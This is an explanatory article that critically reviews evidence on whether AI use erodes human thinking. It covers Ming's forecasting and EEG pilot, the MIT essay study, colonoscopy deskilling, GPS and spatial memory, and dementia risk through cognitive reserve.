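A tutor that withholds answers can't help students who won't use it. Ming's volunteers hated the Socratic model, and people who want answers will go to some trouble to get them. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in a second pilot with stricter warnings. A student whose tutor replies with a question can open another chatbot instead. Companies have little reason to sell a product that users rate 1 out of 10, so the use of such tutors will probably depend on teachers and employers who insist on it.

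But people don't always dislike being refused an answer. In *Development and Implementation of an AI Tutor To Scaffold Problem-Solving*, introductory chemistry students used STEPS, a tutor that asks questions and withholds solutions. Their ratings of it rose over four problems to nearly "very helpful", and some students praised it for not giving them the answers. These students were trying to learn chemistry, whereas Ming's volunteers were forecasting things like the price of oil and needed only the answer. STEPS also gave students feedback on their attempts. In the essay *What Educational AI Should Refuse To Do*, Towle (2026), an English teacher, warns that "withholding an answer should never mean abandoning a learner".

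Towle proposes that an AI tool shouldn't supply the student's claim, choose the evidence, settle a question worth leaving open, or make the final judgement. It can still raise objections, point out gaps and remove obstacles that teach nothing. Shen and Tamkin found such an obstacle in a later pilot, when people working without AI got stuck on basic Python formatting that had nothing to do with Trio. The researchers added formatting hints before the main study so that people would spend their effort on learning Trio. A Socratic model that withholds everything also withholds this kind of help, which may be part of why Ming's users found it so irritating.

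Low ratings don't prove that a tool has failed, either. Microsoft's review found that students often overestimate how much they have learned with AI, so they may prefer the tool that teaches them less. Ming would need to measure her users' skills as well as their satisfaction to know which tool served them better.

### Ming's advice, and how much of it anyone has tested

Ming's best-known suggestion is the "Nemesis prompt". She writes a chapter herself, then tells the chatbot that it is her lifelong enemy, that it has found every mistake she has ever made, and that it should explain in detail what is wrong with the draft. Next she has it play a bored reader and say why the chapter doesn't matter. She recommends the same routine for children's essays. The writer has to think before the AI contributes anything, which fits the trial results for people who used AI to support their own work. But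 Ming offers no trial of the prompt itself. A chatbot told to find mistakes may also invent some, and a beginner would have trouble telling which criticisms are wrong.

Ming recommends that parents and teachers reward good questions as well as right answers. She told Worth that a recent experiment found this made children more curious, but she didn't name the study, and a more curious child won't necessarily argue with a chatbot. She also suggests a "failure diary", in which children record their mistakes and connect them to what they learned. The idea is sensible, since Shen and Tamkin's programmers seem to have learned a lot from fixing their own errors. But Ming cites no test of it, or of her advice that parents use AI out loud in front of their children, arguing with it and catching its mistakes.

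Ming proposes a new kind of benchmark for the industry that would score AI models by what happens to the people who use them. Her nonprofit, The Human Trust, is beginning to develop it under the name Hybrid Intelligence Index. She wants to know which models lower their users' risk of dying, which do the most for creativity, and which produce the largest economic gains over a lifetime.

The index would measure what Ming cares about, but it will be hard to build. She says results depend far more on the person than on the model, so a model that attracted curious users would score well regardless of its effect on them. To compare models fairly, her team would have to randomly assign similar people to each one. Lifetime outcomes also take decades to measure, while Ming says a new generation of AI takes six months to build. A more practical version would test people without AI a few weeks after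 they had used each model, much as the Middlebury researchers did.

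## Brain activity, lost skills and the dementia warning

When Ming says that AI weakens thinking, she may mean that people make less effort while using it, that they lose a skill over months, or that they face a greater risk of dementia decades later. Each of these could be true without the others. For example, a driver who follows a satnav makes less effort today but may still remember the route, and even a driver who forgets it may never develop dementia. Researchers can detect a change in effort with electrodes within minutes, but a change in dementia risk could take half a century to appear.

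### Ming's EEG recordings

An EEG, or electroencephalogram, records the tiny voltages that appear on the scalp when many brain cells are active in step. The voltages rise and fall in rhythms, which researchers divide into bands by speed, from delta (below about 4 cycles a second) to gamma (above about 30). Gamma power is the strength of the gamma rhythms, and relative gamma power is usually their share of the whole signal. Gamma power often rises when people concentrate, so Ming uses it as a sign of mental effort. It is hard to measure because muscles in the face, jaw and scalp produce electrical activity at the same speeds, so frowning or talking can look like hard thinking on an EEG.

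Midway through the forecasting pilot, Ming recorded seven volunteers with a mobile EEG. Automators averaged 43% less gamma activity than people who worked without AI. She doesn't say how many of the seven were Automators or how much individuals varied. With so few people, one unusual volunteer could account for much of the gap. The recordings were also unblinded, so the researchers could know who was using AI. Ming calls gamma a "contested" measure of engagement and says she reports the result only to motivate a better study.

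Talking may explain part of the difference, because jaw muscle activity can show up in the recordings. Her forecasters worked in teams, and three people arguing about the price of oil talk more than three people reading a chatbot's answer. Ming doesn't describe how she removed muscle activity from the recordings.

Lichtenberg and Worth's figure of "roughly 40%" is a fair rounding, but other details in their accounts differ from the paper. Lichtenberg writes that gamma activity "dropped" when most students handed a question to the AI, which sounds as if Ming measured the same students before and after. The paper compares different people, whose gamma levels may have differed anyway. Worth refers to "EEG studies" and applies the drop to Validators as well as Automators, but the paper describes one set of recordings and gives no figure for Validators.

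Ming also told Lichtenberg that the drop was like going from a hard maths problem to watching television. Her paper doesn't mention recording anyone doing either. She could have tested the comparison by recording each volunteer doing maths, watching television and using the chatbot.

Even a perfect recording of brain activity would only confirm that copying an answer takes less effort than working one out, which few people doubt. It couldn't show whether the person who copied the answer would find the next problem harder.

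### The MIT essay study

Ming and the press often point to a larger EEG study from the MIT Media Lab. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 54 adults from universities around Boston into three groups of 18. One group used ChatGPT, another could search the web but not use AI, and the third had no tools. Each person wrote three essays, in sessions spread over four months, on questions such as whether loyalty requires unconditional support. They had 20 minutes per essay and wore a headset with 32 electrodes.

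The study measured something different from Ming's EEG result, although people sometimes take it as support for hers. Kosmyna and colleagues looked at connectivity, which is roughly how well the signal at one electrode predicts the signal at another a moment later. They reported it for four bands slower than gamma and did not analyze EEG power, which the website for *Your Brain on ChatGPT* lists as a limitation. They reported that connectivity was strongest in people writing without tools, weaker in those using a search engine and weakest in those using ChatGPT.

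After each session, the researchers asked everyone to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. The table shows how many gave a correct quotation.

| Session | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Second | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Third | 12 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The first result is startling, but nobody in that session knew the question was coming. Once they expected it, most of the ChatGPT users could answer it. They still failed more often than the others, but in groups of this size a gap of six failures against two would arise by chance more than one time in five. The ChatGPT users seem to have remembered little of their essays when they had no reason to, which looks more like a lapse of attention than a loss of memory.

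Quoting a sentence is also a poor test of learning, as Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comment on*, a critique of the study. A writer can forget the exact words and still understand the argument. Kosmyna's team asked people to summarise their main points, which would have been a better test, but Stanković and colleagues found no results reported for that question.

Only the fourth session tested whether any effects lasted. Eighteen people returned and switched conditions, so nine former ChatGPT users wrote without tools and nine people who had written unaided used ChatGPT. Everyone chose a topic they had already written about. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker brain connectivity than the unaided group had reached in its later sessions, which is the main evidence for the "cognitive debt" in the paper's full title. But their connectivity was higher than the unaided group's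 had been in its first session. They were writing without tools for the first time in the study, while the unaided group had practised three times, so lack of practice could explain the result.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of how well people could quote their essays in that session. In its detailed results, seven of the nine people who had given up ChatGPT quoted their essay correctly, compared with one of the nine who had just started using it. That would mean the memory problem went away when people stopped using ChatGPT. But according to the abstract, the people who had just started using it had better recall. Stanković and colleagues found the same contradiction between the results and the discussion.

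Their other criticisms mostly concern the statistics. They calculate that a study like this needs about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Kosmyna and colleagues also ran up to 1,000 tests on pairs of electrodes. Even if there were no real differences, that many tests at the usual threshold would produce about 50 "significant" results. Researchers can correct for this, but the critics couldn't tell how consistently the team had done so. The team also counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer significant connections isn't necessarily using its brain less. The critics point out that in the beta band, ChatGPT users had more of these connections than people with no tools.

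The search-engine group may be the most useful part of the study, because they had plenty of outside help and still quoted their essays about as well as people who had none. Using a tool doesn't by itself stop people remembering what they write. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Melumad and Yun that supports the same conclusion. People researched a topic with either Google or an AI, then wrote advice for a friend without help. The AI users spent less time learning, learned less and gave shorter advice that readers rated as less helpful. Google users have to open several pages and combine what they find, which the AI does for its users. The experiment fits Ming's case for productive friction better than the brain recordings do.

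Sam Gilbert, a psychologist who studies cognitive offloading, told Nautilus that there is "no neural evidence that I know of" that technology is harming people's overall cognitive skills.

### Doctors, drivers and lost skills

The education trials tested whether people learn less when AI does the work. Experienced people might also lose skills, because keeping a skill takes practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can now mark suspicious spots on the live video.

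Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool. In the three months before it arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the next three months they used the tool for only some patients, and the rate among the 648 examined without it was 22.4%. That is a fall of six percentage points, or about a fifth. The margin of error is wide, from under two points to over ten, but excludes zero.

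Cash and colleagues say that patients in the later period were randomly assigned to have the AI or not. This makes those two groups comparable with each other, but not with the earlier patients. The study had no control group of doctors who never got the tool, so busier clinics or a different mix of patients could also have lowered the rate. If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less careful rather than less able, and the detection rates can't show which happened. A reminder might fix carelessness, but lost ability would require retraining.

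The result is a slight problem for Ming's argument, because these doctors weren't Automators. They steered the camera, examined the bowel themselves and decided what to remove, while the tool only pointed out suspicious areas. If their skill still declined, staying involved in a task isn't enough to protect it, and people need to keep practising the part the machine does.

Ming's favourite comparison is with navigation. She told Business Insider, in *How You Use AI Could Weaken Brain Defense Against Dementia* (2026), that "GPT is the new GPS". The article cites a 2020 McGill University study, *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, in which Dahmani and Bohbot asked 50 regular drivers how much they had used GPS over their lives and tested their spatial memory in virtual environments. The heavier users did worse when they had to find their own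 way. Three years later the researchers retested 13 of the drivers, and those who had used GPS most in the meantime were the ones whose spatial memory had declined most.

Following the same people over time is better than testing them once, but 13 people is a very small sample, and those whose memory was starting to slip might have turned to GPS for that reason. Dahmani and Bohbot checked for this and found that a self-perceived poor sense of direction wasn't why heavy users had taken up GPS. That makes it less likely that memory decline led to GPS use, though people can misjudge their own sense of direction. Only a trial that assigned some drivers to give up GPS for a year or two could settle the question.

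Mansoor reports similar evidence about chatbots in *Over reliance on chatbots can diminish critical thinking skills study finds*. In a four-week MIT study, 67 people judged whether pairs of news headlines and images were real. AI assistants were useful for detecting fakes, but participants who relied on them too much became worse at spotting misinformation. Here too, people who rely heavily on a chatbot may differ in other ways from those who don't.

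If the GPS finding is sound, it supports a narrower claim than the one Ming draws from it. The drivers who navigated less had worse spatial memory, but the study provides no evidence that they also got worse at reading a contract or following an argument. By analogy, someone who has a chatbot write every email may become bad at writing emails. Ming's warning about dementia requires a much more general loss of ability.

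### The dementia warning

Lichtenberg reports that Ming's forecasting experiment drew attention for what she has called a "dementia crisis". The experiment collected no data on dementia, and Ming was more careful when she spoke to Business Insider. "Your chatbot is not giving you Alzheimer's," she said. She worries about "chronic substitution", in which people hand over mental work year after year and so build less cognitive reserve. She is most concerned about young people, and says the effect will depend on how they use AI, not how often.

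Cognitive reserve is the brain's capacity to keep working despite ageing or disease. Researchers proposed it partly because the state of someone's brain doesn't reliably predict how well they think. According to Harvard Health Publishing, more than 30% of adults over 70 have amyloid or tau, the proteins implicated in Alzheimer's, in their brains but no apparent cognitive problems. Reserve may let them compensate for the damage. Two people could have the same disease, and the one with less reserve would show symptoms sooner, which is why Ming can say that chatbots don't cause Alzheimer's and still worry about dementia.

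The correlation between reserve and lower dementia risk is fairly well established. Business Insider cites an analysis of 12,280 adults aged 50 and over in the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing, in which people with high reserve had a 35% lower risk of dementia than people with low reserve. If 10 in every 100 people with low reserve developed dementia, six or seven in every 100 with high reserve would. Ming calls the principle that lifelong mental engagement delays decline "some of the most replicated research we have".

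But finding the same correlation repeatedly doesn't show what causes it. Researchers can't measure reserve directly, so they usually infer it from education, occupation and hobbies. People with more schooling and better jobs also tend to have more money and better health care, and statistical adjustments may not fully account for these advantages. Dementia also develops for years before anyone diagnoses it, so some people give up hobbies such as chess because they are already becoming ill.

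Ming's mechanism also requires AI to reduce the total mental work in a person's life, and neither EEG study measured that total. Someone who saves an hour on a report might spend it watching television or learning the cello. A retired engineer who used a chatbot to take up organic chemistry could end up doing more mental work than before. To test the mechanism, researchers would have to track what people do with the rest of their day.

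Nobody has followed users of generative AI for long enough to know whether it affects their risk of dementia. Even ChatGPT's first users have used it for only four years, and a student who is 20 today won't turn 65 until about 2071. Researchers could get an answer sooner by following people already in their sixties, but those people built much of their cognitive reserve before chatbots existed, so the results might not apply to the young. Ming accepts that the evidence is mostly "correlational or short-term" and that no study has linked AI use to the biological signs of dementia. NUHS+ also reports in *AI making us think less* that there is no current evidence that AI directly causes the brain to shrink.

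### Skills and basic abilities

Cash and colleagues, four psychologists, offer the main opposing view, though they agree with much of what Ming says. They expect that people who hand a task entirely to AI will fail to learn the skill or will gradually lose it, and they cite the colonoscopy study as a likely example. They also agree that how people use AI matters, and that those who stay mentally involved can avoid much of the harm.

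But Cash and colleagues think basic cognitive abilities may be much harder to erode than skills. People learn skills, such as arithmetic or flying a plane, through practice. Basic abilities, such as working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and selective attention, are general capacities that many skills depend on.

Their argument relies on research into brain training. People who practise a memory game for weeks get better at it and at very similar tasks, but their general ability hardly changes. If so much extra practice does little to raise basic abilities, a lack of practice may do little to lower them. On this view, a lawyer who lets a chatbot draft every contract could forget how to draft one without losing any working memory.

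Ming thinks the harm could spread further. She told Business Insider that when people offload thinking, they less often use the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and the prefrontal networks behind attention and self-control. She called these "precisely the systems that matter for cognitive aging". The GPS research gives some support to her claim about the hippocampus, because spatial memory depends on it. The MIT study gives very little, because EEG can't precisely locate activity in deep structures such as the hippocampus, according to the study's website.

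Brain training doesn't refute her, though, because a few weeks of a memory game are very different from forty years of demanding work. Cash and colleagues also cite a review which concluded that the limited gains from training come mainly from using mental resources more efficiently, not from having more of them. Greater efficiency might partly explain why some people cope with a damaged brain better than others. If so, people could lose reserve even if their basic abilities stayed the same.

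Schooling is the biggest challenge to the view that basic abilities resist change. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that education is associated with modest changes in these abilities, and leave open whether years of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, could have a similar effect. Ming's warning is most plausible for children, because they are still learning to read, write and reason, and may never acquire skills that would only weaken in an adult. She wants researchers to start following young users now, because by the time the dementia data arrive, "a generation will have already formed the habit". Such a study could test children's memory, attention and reasoning every year, with no AI allowed during the tests, and would show within a decade whether the heaviest users were falling behind.
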